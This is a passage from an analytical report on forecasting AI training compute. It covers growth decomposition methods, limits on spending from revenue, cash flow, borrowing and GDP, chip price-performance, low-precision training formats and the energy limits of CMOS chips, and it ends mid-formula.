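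The supercomputer trend is also consistent with the growth in training compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds growth of 3.0× a year when counting only company-owned machines and using the fastest number format on each. Training runs that get 1.4× longer each year raise the growth in training compute to 4.2× a year, matching Epoch AI's earlier estimate for the largest models between 2018 and 2024.

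Researchers can split the speed of supercomputers in other ways, and the credit that better hardware gets depends on which split they choose. The same dataset includes electric power and hardware cost:

| Split of supercomputer speed | Growth in the input | Growth in speed per unit of input | Share from the second factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips × speed per chip | 1.6× | 1.6× | 50% |
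| Electric power × speed per watt | 2.0× | 1.34× | 30% |
| Hardware cost × speed per dollar | 1.9× | 1.32× | 30% |

(The 1.32× is 2.5 divided by 1.9. The other growth factors come from separate fits, so they don't multiply to exactly 2.5.)

New chips are faster partly because they are bigger, more expensive and use more electricity. Hardware cost per chip rose about 1.2× a year and power per chip about 1.25×. Better hardware may therefore be credited with half of the growth or with 30% of it for the same machines, depending on whether these increases are counted separately. A forecaster who expects electricity to be the limit should use a split that counts power separately, because chips that are twice as fast but need twice the power provide no more compute from the same electricity supply.

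When growth is given as doubling times, a driver's share of it is the total's doubling time divided by the driver's. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every 7 months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reports that the record for power capacity has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. Power therefore accounts for 7 ÷ 10, or 70%, of the growth in computing capacity, the same share as in the longer supercomputer data.

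### Dividing an increase between drivers

Log shares divide a growth factor, but sometimes people want to divide an absolute increase, for example to find how many of last quarter's extra H100-equivalents came from better chips. The answer depends on the order in which they change the factors.

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter. Their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, so the average chip had 2 ÷ 1.65, or about 1.21, times as much computing power as in the previous quarter.

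If the number of chips changes first, shipping 65% more of the old mix adds 650,000 H100-equivalents, and making all those chips faster adds the remaining 350,000. If speed changes first, faster chips add about 210,000, and the larger number of chips adds 790,000. So the growth in numbers accounts for either 65% or 79% of the increase, depending on the order. The two results differ by 140,000 H100-equivalents because both factors rose; if only one had risen, the order wouldn't matter.

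The share of growth assigned to a driver depends on the order in which the drivers change, and the range of possible shares widens with more drivers. At Epoch AI's median rates, training compute grows from 1 to 3.65 units in a year. Longer training accounts for 20% of this increase if it changes first and 48% if it changes last.

Three drivers can change in 6 orders, and four can change in 24. In *Structural decomposition techniques* (1998), Dietzenbacher and Los analyzed the Dutch economy between 1986 and 1992 using four factors and found that the results varied widely across all 24 orders.

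The *Shapley method* removes the dependence on order by averaging over every possible order. It uses a formula from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. *A shapley decomposition of carbon emissions without residuals* (Albrecht, François and Schoors, 2002) applied it to emissions in four European countries. In the Broadcom example, the average of 650,000 and 790,000 is 720,000, so the number of chips accounts for 72% of the increase and speed for 28%.

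Another solution is the *logarithmic mean Divisia index* (LMDI). If compute rises from C₀ to C₁ while a driver rises from x₀ to x₁, the method assigns that driver

L × ln(x₁ ÷ x₀), where L = (C₁ − C₀) ÷ ln(C₁ ÷ C₀)

L is the logarithmic mean of C₀ and C₁. For Broadcom it is 1 million ÷ ln 2, or about 1.44 million. Multiplying L by ln 1.65 gives the contribution from the number of chips, about 720,000 H100-equivalents, and multiplying it by ln 1.21 gives the contribution from speed, about 280,000. The contributions always add up to the full increase because the logarithms of the drivers' growth factors add up to ln(C₁ ÷ C₀).

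A Divisia index treats growth as continuous. Over a very short time, both factors change so little that their joint effect is negligible, so the order doesn't matter and the analyst can add up the small changes. If growth is steady, L is the average level of compute over the period, and the formula gives the exact sum. For a simple product, each driver's portion of the increase equals its log share, so Epoch AI's share formula is LMDI expressed in percentages.

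Energy researchers partly rediscovered these methods. *Decomposition analysis* (de Boer and Rodrigues, 2019) points out that the additive Shapley method extends a formula Bennet published in 1920 for separating changes in price from changes in quantity, and that the additive form of LMDI matches one Montgomery published in 1929.

The methods often agree closely. De Boer (2008) returned to the Dutch example in *Additive structural decomposition analysis and index number theory* and found that the averages and the logarithmic method gave similar answers. The energy researcher B. W. Ang had earlier compared methods and recommended LMDI, and *The LMDI approach to decomposition analysis* (2005) gives practical guidance on using it.

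Over long periods of fast growth, however, log shares and Shapley shares can differ a lot. At Epoch AI's rates of 1.69× a year for the number of chips and 1.41× for speed, the log share of the number of chips is 60% over any period. The Shapley share is also 60% over one year but falls to 51% over ten. After ten years, almost all of the increase is the joint effect, which the Shapley method divides equally however fast each factor grew. An analyst can avoid this by applying the Shapley method to each year and adding up the results, but log shares are simpler and suit exponential growth better.

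LMDI can't handle zeros directly, because zero has no logarithm. Zeros come up when an analyst adds together several types of chip, because a new type starts from zero sales. The usual remedy, according to de Boer and Rodrigues, is to replace the zero with a very small positive number.

Looking at chip types separately also shows where growth in speed per chip comes from. In Epoch AI's sales data, Nvidia sold 2.7 times as many AI chips in the last quarter of 2023 as a year earlier, and the average chip was 2.2 times as fast. The average rose because buyers had moved from the A100 to the H100, not because any individual model had become faster. Once nearly everyone had moved, the average could not keep growing this way until Nvidia released another generation.

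Halting one driver can reduce compute by much more than its share of the growth suggests. If training time had stopped growing and the other drivers had continued as before, compute would have grown about 2.7× a year (4.17 ÷ 1.53). Over five years, that is 150-fold growth instead of 1,260-fold, which leaves compute at about an eighth of its level on the old trend, even though training time's share is only a third. This assumes developers wouldn't react. Epoch AI, which expects a limit on run length to slow compute growth after 2027, notes that they could respond by training on more chips.

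### Counting training time once

The cost of a training run depends on its length, while the purchase price of the chips does not. Suppose a developer pays $4 billion for a cluster that will be useful for four years, so a year of its use costs $1 billion. A three-month training run costs $250 million. A six-month run costs $500 million and performs twice as many operations, but the cluster still costs $4 billion.

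A forecaster can start from either amount:

training compute = cost of the run × operations per dollar

training compute = price of the cluster × peak speed per dollar × duration × utilisation

A forecaster who multiplies a run's cost by its duration counts time twice, and would calculate that the six-month run used four times as much compute as the three-month run.

The two kinds of spending have also grown at different rates. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that the hardware cost of leading systems grew 1.9× a year, compared with an earlier estimate of 2.4× for the cost of training runs. It attributes part of the difference to runs getting 1.4× longer each year. Multiplying 1.9 by 1.4 gives about 2.7×, which is within the training-cost estimate's interval of 2.0× to 2.9×. The paper also cites the rising cost of research staff, but that can't explain the difference if the 2.4× covers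 only hardware and energy, as Epoch AI has described it.

Checking the total against measured growth may not reveal that time has been counted twice. With speed per dollar growing 1.32× a year, the correct product for the supercomputers is 1.9 × 1.32 × 1.4, or about 3.5×. The product that counts time twice is 2.4 × 1.32 × 1.4, or about 4.4×. Measured training compute grew about 4.2× a year, which is closer to the wrong product. The correct one falls short because the 2.5× trend behind it (1.9 × 1.32) includes government machines, which grew more slowly, and counts only 16-bit speed. The only reliable way to catch the mistake is to write out the units and check that hours appear once.

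### How the choice of years changes the trend

A growth rate also depends on the years it covers. Epoch AI estimated that quarterly sales of compute had grown 3.3× a year since 2022, and later that they had grown 2.5× a year since 2024. Over four years, sales would grow 119-fold at the first rate and 39-fold at the second.

The difference comes mostly from the surge of 2023. Sales grew 6× that year and 2.5× in each of the next two, an average of 3.35× a year. That is almost exactly the earlier figure of 3.3×, which is therefore a fair average for the whole period.

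The confidence interval for the 3.3× trend ran from 2.7× to 4.1×, which excludes 2.5×. Epoch AI calculated it from the standard error of the slope, so it covers uncertainty about the best single growth rate for those years, but not the possibility that growth had already settled at a different rate.

Gaps in the data may also have raised the 3.3× somewhat. Epoch AI had figures for Nvidia from the start of 2022 and for Google from the end of that year, but for AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024. Those three companies supplied about 25% of the compute sold in the first quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI's own table, so including them raises that quarter's total by a third. Epoch AI expected the gaps to have little effect because the three made up less than 10% of the total at that point. That is about right for all the chips sold up to then, but Epoch AI fitted its trend to quarterly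 sales. If the three had also supplied 25% in 2022 and 2023, which is probably too high, the fitted growth would have been about 3.0× a year instead of 3.3×.

A shorter window can be less accurate because it will tend to underestimate growth if it ends just before a new generation of chips and overestimate it if it ends just after. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations. Nvidia had started shipping its next chips, Rubin, but hadn't yet recorded any sales of them in the quarter ending in July 2026.

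A forecaster setting an upper bound can state what they assume about future surges instead of extrapolating an average that includes a past one. Three years of growth at 2.5× per year and one more year like 2023 would multiply quarterly sales by about 94. Reaching the factor of 119 implied by the older trend would require both that surge and faster growth in the other three years.

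## Investment and the limits on spending

Developers have increased training compute mainly by spending more, so an upper bound on compute depends on how much they can spend. Forecasters use "spending" for at least four different amounts. The smallest is the cost of one training run, which is still around $1 billion or less for the models whose compute outsiders can estimate. The largest is the whole industry's investment, which is approaching $1 trillion a year.

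### Four amounts called "spending"

The *cost of one run* is the value of the chip time that the final training run took up. In Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), the hardware part of that cost is

hardware cost = (training time ÷ time until replacement) × number of chips × price per chip

The cost of a training run includes electricity as well as chips, but not salaries, experiments or failed runs. At the $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation of the earlier example, Grok 4's 5×10²⁶ FLOP would have cost about $700 million.

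A cluster costs much more to buy than to use for a single training run. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If the up-front cost is spread over five years, the total is $8.5 billion a year, so a three-month run on the entire site would cost about $2.1 billion. A forecaster who took the $38 billion as the cost of the run would overestimate its compute 18-fold.

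A company's *compute bill* is what it pays in a year for all its computing, including the chips that serve its customers. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's bill is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

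*Capital expenditure*, or capex, is what companies spend on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up the capex of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. These four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027. The totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses.

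| Amount | Recent value | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one run | about $0.7 billion (Grok 4, 2025) | 3.5× |
| Price of a one-gigawatt data centre | $38 billion | about 2.3× for the largest site |
| Compute bill, Anthropic | about $40 billion (annual rate, third quarter of 2026) | 4× |
| Compute bill, OpenAI | $50 billion (2026) | 3× |
| Capex, four largest spenders | $720–740 billion (2026) | about 1.7× |

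The 2.3× is the growth in power capacity at the largest data centre, which doubles every 10 months. It is only a rough proxy for growth in price, since the two match only if the cost per gigawatt stays constant. The 1.7× is Epoch AI's trend for the four companies and Oracle from 2023 to early 2026.

These amounts overlap, so adding them counts the same chips twice. When Amazon buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, the purchase appears immediately in Amazon's capex and over several years in Anthropic's compute bill.

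For any ceiling on spending, the same formula gives the date at which spending reaches it. If spending S grows by a factor g each year and the ceiling M grows by a factor h, then

years until the ceiling = ln(M ÷ S) ÷ ln(g ÷ h)

If h is larger than g, the ceiling moves away faster than spending approaches it.

### Revenue

A company that raises no outside money can't pay more for compute than its customers bring in:

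compute bill ≤ revenue − other costs

Anthropic was slightly over this limit in the third quarter of 2026. Its revenue was $16.96 billion and its operating loss was $567 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), a report on the company's filing to go public. Compute took up nearly 60% of revenue. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that a main cause of the loss was $5 billion of computing capacity that Anthropic had secured through short-term commitments, which cost much more than multiyear ones.

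Until recently, compute spending was getting further below this ceiling. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about 13 times what it had been a year earlier, while its compute and infrastructure expenses were 4.3 times as high. But the gap between these growth rates has narrowed. Revenue rose 47% from the second quarter to the third, equivalent to 4.6× a year. If revenue growth fell to 2× a year and the compute bill kept growing 4× a year, compute alone would use up all the revenue in nine months, according to the formula.

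Anthropic has also already promised much of its future revenue. It has committed to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, and Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts the amount due within 12 months at $70 billion. Growth of 4× a year would bring the compute bill for those months to about $100 billion, so Anthropic would need to sign more contracts to stay on trend. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) estimates that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup its commitments.

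*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue of $105 billion a year by August 2026. Their revenue had tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and grown another 3.5× in the first eight months of 2026. (The two companies' figures aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic counts the full price of what it sells through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share.) At 3× a year, revenue would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. You and Bye call this extrapolation very naive, but it shows roughly when growth must slow unless the economy changes radically.

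### Operating cash flow

Most of the money for data centres comes from the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud services. They can pay for construction out of *operating cash flow*, the cash that a business generates before it invests any:

capex ≤ operating cash flow

In June 2026 Epoch AI fitted trends to capital expenditure (capex) and operating cash flow for Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Capex was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%, and the trend lines crossed around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash-flow trend in a different quarter moved the crossing one quarter earlier or later.

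The crossing came at about the time Epoch AI had expected, or slightly sooner. *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026) reports that the five companies generated $542.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and spent $556.9 billion on capex, the first such shortfall in data going back to 2011. Epoch AI had expected Alphabet to cross in early 2027 and Meta in late 2027, but both spent more than they took in during the third quarter of 2026, though Alphabet's quarter also included a European fine.

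The companies kept spending, first by cutting share buybacks by 83% and then by raising money from outside. Amazon's capex in the third quarter was $75.9 billion against operating cash flow of $42.4 billion, and it issued $48.1 billion of long-term debt. Alphabet raised $29 billion from debt and about $12.4 billion by selling shares.

Cash flow is therefore a poor upper bound on spending, but it shows how much of the recent growth now depends on lenders and investors. Annual growth of 1.7× in capex and 1.49× in price-performance multiplies to 2.5×, which matches Epoch AI's figure for growth in newly sold compute since 2024. If capex could grow only as fast as cash flow, at 1.23× a year, newly sold compute would grow about 1.8× a year (1.23 × 1.49).

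### Borrowing and outside capital

With outside money the limit becomes

capex ≤ operating cash flow + new debt + share sales + cash reserves used − payouts to shareholders

Lenders usually judge a company's debt against its earnings or cash flow, so a forecaster can cap total debt at some multiple of annual operating cash flow. The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026) cites an estimate by the rating agency Moody's that the five hyperscalers and CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company, have roughly $460 billion in direct debt. That is less than two thirds of the five hyperscalers' annual operating cash flow.

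The table below scales the first nine months of 2026 up to a full year, continues Epoch AI's two trends, and assumes the companies borrow the whole shortfall.

| Year | Operating cash flow | Capex | Debt at end of year | Debt ÷ cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.72 trillion | $0.74 trillion | $0.5 trillion | 0.7 |
| 2027 | $0.89 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $0.9 trillion | 1.0 |
| 2028 | $1.1 trillion | $2.1 trillion | $1.9 trillion | 1.7 |
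| 2029 | $1.3 trillion | $3.6 trillion | $4.2 trillion | 3.1 |

The companies would reach their borrowing limit in early 2029 if lenders stop at twice annual cash flow, or in about the middle of 2030 if they stop at four times. These estimates leave out interest, dividends and share sales, and successful investments would raise cash flow above the assumed trend. Still, borrowing could plausibly sustain 70% growth for two or three more years, but probably not for ten.

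Some borrowers reach their limits much earlier. Oracle's capex was 174% of its operating cash flow in the fiscal year that ended in May 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026). The rating agency S&P has since cut Oracle to one notch above junk, which many investors avoid.

AI companies can borrow far more than their own finances would seem to allow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the project. About $34.5 billion of this pays for Google's TPU chips. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years and repays the lenders from the lease payments. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips,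 covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. Google similarly backs the loans for the buildings.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. That seems right for the next year or two, particularly since the same lenders want to finance more than 20 gigawatts of equipment through 2028. The evidence is weaker for longer forecasts. Broadcom backed all but $4.5 billion of the chip debt, and the lenders of that $4.5 billion, who are also the last to be repaid, demanded 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%. Anthropic is thus relying on its suppliers' credit, and one of those suppliers, Google, already spends more than it takes in. A forecaster who adds up what AI companies and their suppliers can each borrow would count some borrowing capacity twice.

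### A share of national output

Beyond borrowing, the natural ceiling is a share s of a country's or the world's output:

spending ≤ s × GDP

Cotra's 2020 report set s at 1% of US GDP for a single training run. *Transformative AI and Compute* traces this figure to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which each took up around 0.5% of US GDP for four years. Cotra judged that AI would be worth more, economically and strategically, and allowed twice that share for up to five years.

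The ceiling would be much lower if Cotra had used dollars instead of shares of GDP. Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, a report for the think tank CNAS, puts peak spending on Apollo at $25 billion a year in 2022 prices. Scharre uses a US GDP of $23 trillion, and half a percent of that is $115 billion. The same share now buys a much larger project because the economy has grown several-fold since the 1960s.

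A country could spend more than 1% of GDP. Scharre notes that US defence spending exceeded 12% of GDP in the early 1950s and reached 36% in the Second World War. Cotra's 1% figure is a judgement about what a government or company would be willing to spend, so it is reasonable for a central forecast but less safe as an upper bound.

The AI industry as a whole already takes a larger share of US GDP than the megaprojects did. Epoch AI found that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking amounted to 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, nearly three times Apollo's share. Worldwide AI capex of $1 trillion a year would be about 3% of US GDP, or almost 1% of world output. Cotra's ceiling of 1% of US GDP applies to a single training run, so these industry-wide totals do not exceed it. On these numbers, the ceiling is about $330 billion, more than six times OpenAI's entire compute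 bill for 2026.

World output limits how long the biggest developers can keep quadrupling their compute each year. Once they use most of the world's chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry's. At current price-performance trends, growth of 4× a year would then require capex to grow 2.7× a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, capex would exceed today's world output in about five years. Epoch AI therefore thinks such growth is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate the economy dramatically.

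### Earlier estimates of when spending would hit a limit

Several forecasts extrapolate the cost of training runs until it reaches a ceiling. The best known is *AI and Compute* (2022), by Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to Scharre's summary, the paper took a 2018 finding that the compute used to train the largest models doubled every 3.4 months, and assumed that compute per dollar doubled every two to four years. The cost of a run would then grow 8× to 10× a year and exceed US GDP between June 2026 and May 2027.

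Lohn and Musser meant this as proof that the trend had to break, and argued that it could last only two or three more years. It had probably broken already, since later studies found that the largest models' compute was doubling about every seven months.

Scharre used the seven-month figure, and assumed that price-performance doubled every 25.2 months. Doublings per month subtract, so costs would double every 9.7 months:

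1/7.0 − 1/25.2 ≈ 1/9.7

In one projection by Scharre, the cost of a training run rises from $50 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2022 to $3.6 billion in 2027, $50 billion in 2030 and $8 trillion in 2036. Scharre assumed that private companies could spend tens of billions of dollars a year on training, so they would reach their limit in the late 2020s, at about 1,000 times the compute of GPT-4. In a second projection, growth slows because the doubling time lengthens by 1.5 months each year, a number Scharre calls arbitrary. A run would then cost $1 billion by 2027 and would not reach $100 billion until 2041.

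| Forecast | Growth in cost of a run | Ceiling | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carey (2018) | 5× to 8× a year | $20 billion, for companies | 2021–2022 |
| Lohn and Musser (2022) | 8× to 10× | US GDP | 2026–2027 |
| Epoch AI (2023), past trend | 3.1× | $233 billion, 1% of US GDP | 2032 |
| Epoch AI (2023), best guess | 1.6× | $233 billion | 2040 |
| Scharre (2024) | 2.4× | tens of billions | late 2020s |

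The dates differ mainly because the growth rates differ. Epoch AI's two rows have the same ceiling, but their dates are eight years apart, even though the best guess starts from a far more expensive run.

Spending has since shown little sign of the slowdown that some of these forecasters expected. Scharre's main projection implies about $650 million for a run in 2025, close to the rough estimate of $700 million for Grok 4, while the slower one implies about $410 million. The ceiling on spending, which Scharre inferred partly from the capex of Meta and Amazon, has also risen. In 2022, Meta's capex was $32 billion and Amazon's was $59 billion. For 2026, Meta expects $135–145 billion and Amazon expects about $220 billion, roughly four times as much.

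These changes partly cancel out. If the cost of a training run grows 3.5× a year from $700 million in mid-2025, it would reach $20 billion in early 2028 and a ceiling four times as high, $80 billion, in spring 2029. Scharre's estimate of the "late 2020s" still looks reasonable for private companies, although the ceiling and growth rate it relies on now look too low.

Even forecasts for the current year have been far off. In January 2026 analysts expected the five hyperscalers to spend about $485 billion on capex that year, and by July they expected around $730 billion, according to Khaleej Times.

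### How little the date depends on the ceiling

Suppose that OpenAI's compute bill is $50 billion a year in mid-2026 and triples every year, and that US GDP stays at about $33 trillion. By the formula, the bill would reach a ceiling of 1% of GDP, or $330 billion, after ln(330 ÷ 50) ÷ ln 3 ≈ 1.7 years.

| Ceiling, as a share of US GDP | Amount | Years | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $330 billion | 1.7 | early 2028 |
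| 2% | $660 billion | 2.3 | late 2028 |
| 12% (defence, early 1950s) | $4 trillion | 4.0 | mid-2030 |
| 36% (defence, Second World War) | $12 trillion | 5.0 | mid-2031 |
| 100% | $33 trillion | 5.9 | mid-2032 |

If spending triples every year, doubling the ceiling delays the date spending reaches it by ln 2 ÷ ln 3 = 0.63 years, or 7.6 months, whatever the original ceiling. The delay is 7.9 months if GDP grows 5% a year. Two people who disagree about whether a company could spend 1% or 2% of GDP on compute therefore disagree by less than eight months about when this growth must end.

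The growth rate matters more. The bill reaches 1% of GDP after 2.7 years if it grows 2× a year, and after 1.4 years if it grows 4× a year. Slower growth also makes the ceiling more important, since doubling the ceiling adds a year at 2× growth and about 16 months at 1.7×, the annual growth rate of industry capex.

The spending ceiling does, however, strongly affect how much compute developers can buy. Once spending has reached the ceiling, a ceiling twice as high lets developers buy twice as much compute in every later year. A forecaster can be fairly confident about when spending growth must slow and still be wrong by a factor of ten about how much compute developers will be buying by then.

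## Hardware performance per dollar and the length of training runs

Even with a fixed budget, developers can get more operations by buying better chips or by training for longer. Estimates of growth in performance per dollar range from about 1.3× to 1.5× a year. Over five years, those rates would give between 4 and 7 times as much computing power for the same money.

### What the average dollar buys

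Epoch AI's formula for the price-performance of a quarter's chip sales takes number formats into account:

total of (peak speed × bits per number × chips sold) ÷ total of (price × chips sold)

Multiplying operations per second by the number of bits puts different number formats on the same scale. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 2×10¹⁵ on 8-bit numbers gets the same score in both formats.

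By this measure, the average dollar bought 2.5 times as much at the end of 2025 as at the start of 2023. The end points imply growth of 40% a year, while a line fitted to all twelve quarters gives the 49% quoted earlier (90% interval 36% to 66%). The first quarter of 2023 was unusually good because chips other than Nvidia's A100 and H100 made up almost a third of spending and offered more performance per dollar.

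Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These chips (the GB200 and GB300) accounted for none of the spending in the third quarter of 2024 and 79% of it in the last quarter of 2025.

| Purchase, late 2025 | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.8 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.3 |
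| Average of all chips sold | 2.3 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.4 |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.9 |

By then the average dollar already bought as much performance as a dollar spent on a GB300. Any further growth in performance per dollar had to come from a newer generation or from a shift towards chips like Google's and Amazon's.

Comparing flagship chips gives a similar long-run rate. In constant dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 and has roughly 200 times the performance. Its performance per dollar is therefore about 37 times as high, which is growth of 1.49× a year over nine years. But studies that fit trends to many chips by release date have found slower growth. Epoch AI's 2022 *Trends in GPU price-performance* found a doubling time of about 2.5 years, or 1.32× a year, and a later Epoch AI estimate was 1.35×, with an interval of 1.25× to 1.47×. The 1.49×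 since 2023 may be somewhat high as a long-run rate, because it includes one complete change of generation in under three years of data.

Inflation makes a smaller difference. The 49% falls to 45% without the inflation adjustment. A forecaster who multiplies spending in current dollars by price-performance in constant dollars will overestimate compute by about 3% after one year and 15% after five.

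### Chips, racks and whole data centres

Epoch AI's prices leave out the cost of the server, which matters a lot for Nvidia's next generation, Rubin. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*, the bank Morgan Stanley expected Nvidia to charge about $55,000 for a Rubin chip. The P100 comparison implies roughly $42,000 for a GB300, so the price per chip rises about 1.3×. But the price of a rack roughly doubles, from about $4 million for GB300s to $7.8 million for 72 Rubin chips.

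卜 reports in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* that the brokerage Bernstein puts the Rubin rack at $9.1 million because it expects memory to get much more expensive by 2027. Bernstein also calculates that the rack performs 3.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as a Blackwell rack.

| Price used | Rise in price | Gain in 8-bit speed per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Chip alone | 1.3× | 2.7× |
| Rack, Morgan Stanley | 1.95× | 1.8× |
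| Rack, Bernstein | 2.3× | 1.5× |

(The last row compares Bernstein's price for Rubin with Morgan Stanley's for the GB300, which may exaggerate the rise.)

According to Bernstein's figures, chips make up 44% of the cost of a rack, and racks make up 68% of the $47 billion cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, so chips are only about 30% of the total. If chips halved in price and nothing else changed, the data centre would cost 15% less.

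Nvidia advertises a much larger improvement. Hsiao (2026), in *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*, reports the company's figure of about one-tenth the GB200's cost per million tokens (words or pieces of words). That figure is for running finished models, which depends heavily on memory and networking as well as peak speed. Epoch AI similarly found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6×. Training compute is measured in operations, so a forecast of it should use the smaller gain in peak speed.

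### The seller's margin

The price of a chip depends on the seller's gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates a margin of about 80% on the Blackwell chip, which implies a price of about $32,000. If Nvidia cut the margin to 60%, the price would fall to $16,000 and a dollar would buy twice as much computing power from the same chip. Selling at cost would make it five times as much, the most that margin cuts could provide.

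Some of the advantage of Google's and Amazon's chips arises because Epoch AI uses the price these companies pay their manufacturing partners, which leaves out any margin of their own. If Google added an 80% margin to the TPU v6e, the chip would offer about 1.2 times the performance per dollar of an H100 instead of 5.9 times. Google's cost is the right price for a forecast of Google's own training runs, but it is too low for a developer that rents TPUs.

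Nvidia's margin doesn't seem likely to fall sharply soon. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reports a company-wide gross margin of 74.8% in the quarter ending in October 2026. Nvidia expected 71–72% in the next quarter because it was absorbing higher component costs on existing orders. It planned to recover some of the lost margin through new prices. Memory is nearly half the production cost of a B200, and Bernstein expects the price of the latest high-bandwidth memory to rise from about $17 to $53 per gigabyte by 2027. Performance per dollar could therefore stop improving for a year or two even while chips keep getting faster.

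### Gains from shorter numbers

As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. AI developers have gone from 32 bits to 16, and increasingly to 8 or 4.

Machine learning performance per chip has grown about 1.6× a year since 2015, but Epoch AI finds growth of only 1.36× when it measures every chip on 16-bit numbers. Over ten years, those rates give 110-fold and 22-fold growth, and the fivefold difference came from shorter numbers and from tensor cores, circuits built for the matrix arithmetic that AI models use. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that switching from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores had made chips about 10 times as fast, but developers can make that switch only once.

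The 49% a year mostly excludes gains from using shorter numbers, because multiplying by the number of bits cancels them out. But an operation on 4-bit numbers counts as one FLOP of training compute, the same as an operation on 16-bit numbers. A forecaster who uses the 49% should therefore include these gains separately as a single factor, which is at most 2 for a developer that moves from 8 bits to 4.

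New numeric formats have usually spread slowly. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) found that the two main 16-bit formats each took about three years to be used in half of new models. It projected that 8-bit training could become standard by about 2028 and that 4-bit training might follow later.

Nvidia has moved to 4-bit training faster with its own models. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes the first successful 4-bit training of a model with billions of parameters on trillions of tokens, with accuracy comparable to 8-bit training. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model trained in the same format on 25 trillion tokens. To measure how much 4-bit training reduced a larger model's quality, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) tested switching to 16-bit partway through training. Switching after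 5 or 10 trillion tokens reduced the model's prediction error by only about 0.3%.

Some of the computation in training still needs higher-precision numbers. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) report in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* that an 8-billion-parameter model with 4-bit numbers in every layer became unstable after 300 billion tokens of training. Keeping the last 15% of layers in 16-bit fixed the instability, but the model's final error was still just under 1.2% higher than the 16-bit version's. They also found that weaker methods often looked better than stronger ones early in training, so short tests are a poor guide to which methods work best.

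Those 16-bit layers reduce the gain in speed. If they do 15% of the operations, and 4-bit operations run four times as fast as 16-bit ones, the whole run is 1 ÷ (0.85/4 + 0.15), or about 2.8 times as fast as one entirely in 16-bit. It is only 1.4 times as fast as one entirely in 8-bit. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to use fewer bits.

### Physical limits on chips

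Better designs and smaller transistors can continue to improve chips, but physics limits how many operations a chip can get from a joule of energy. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate this limit for CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all of today's chips. They add the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

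energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

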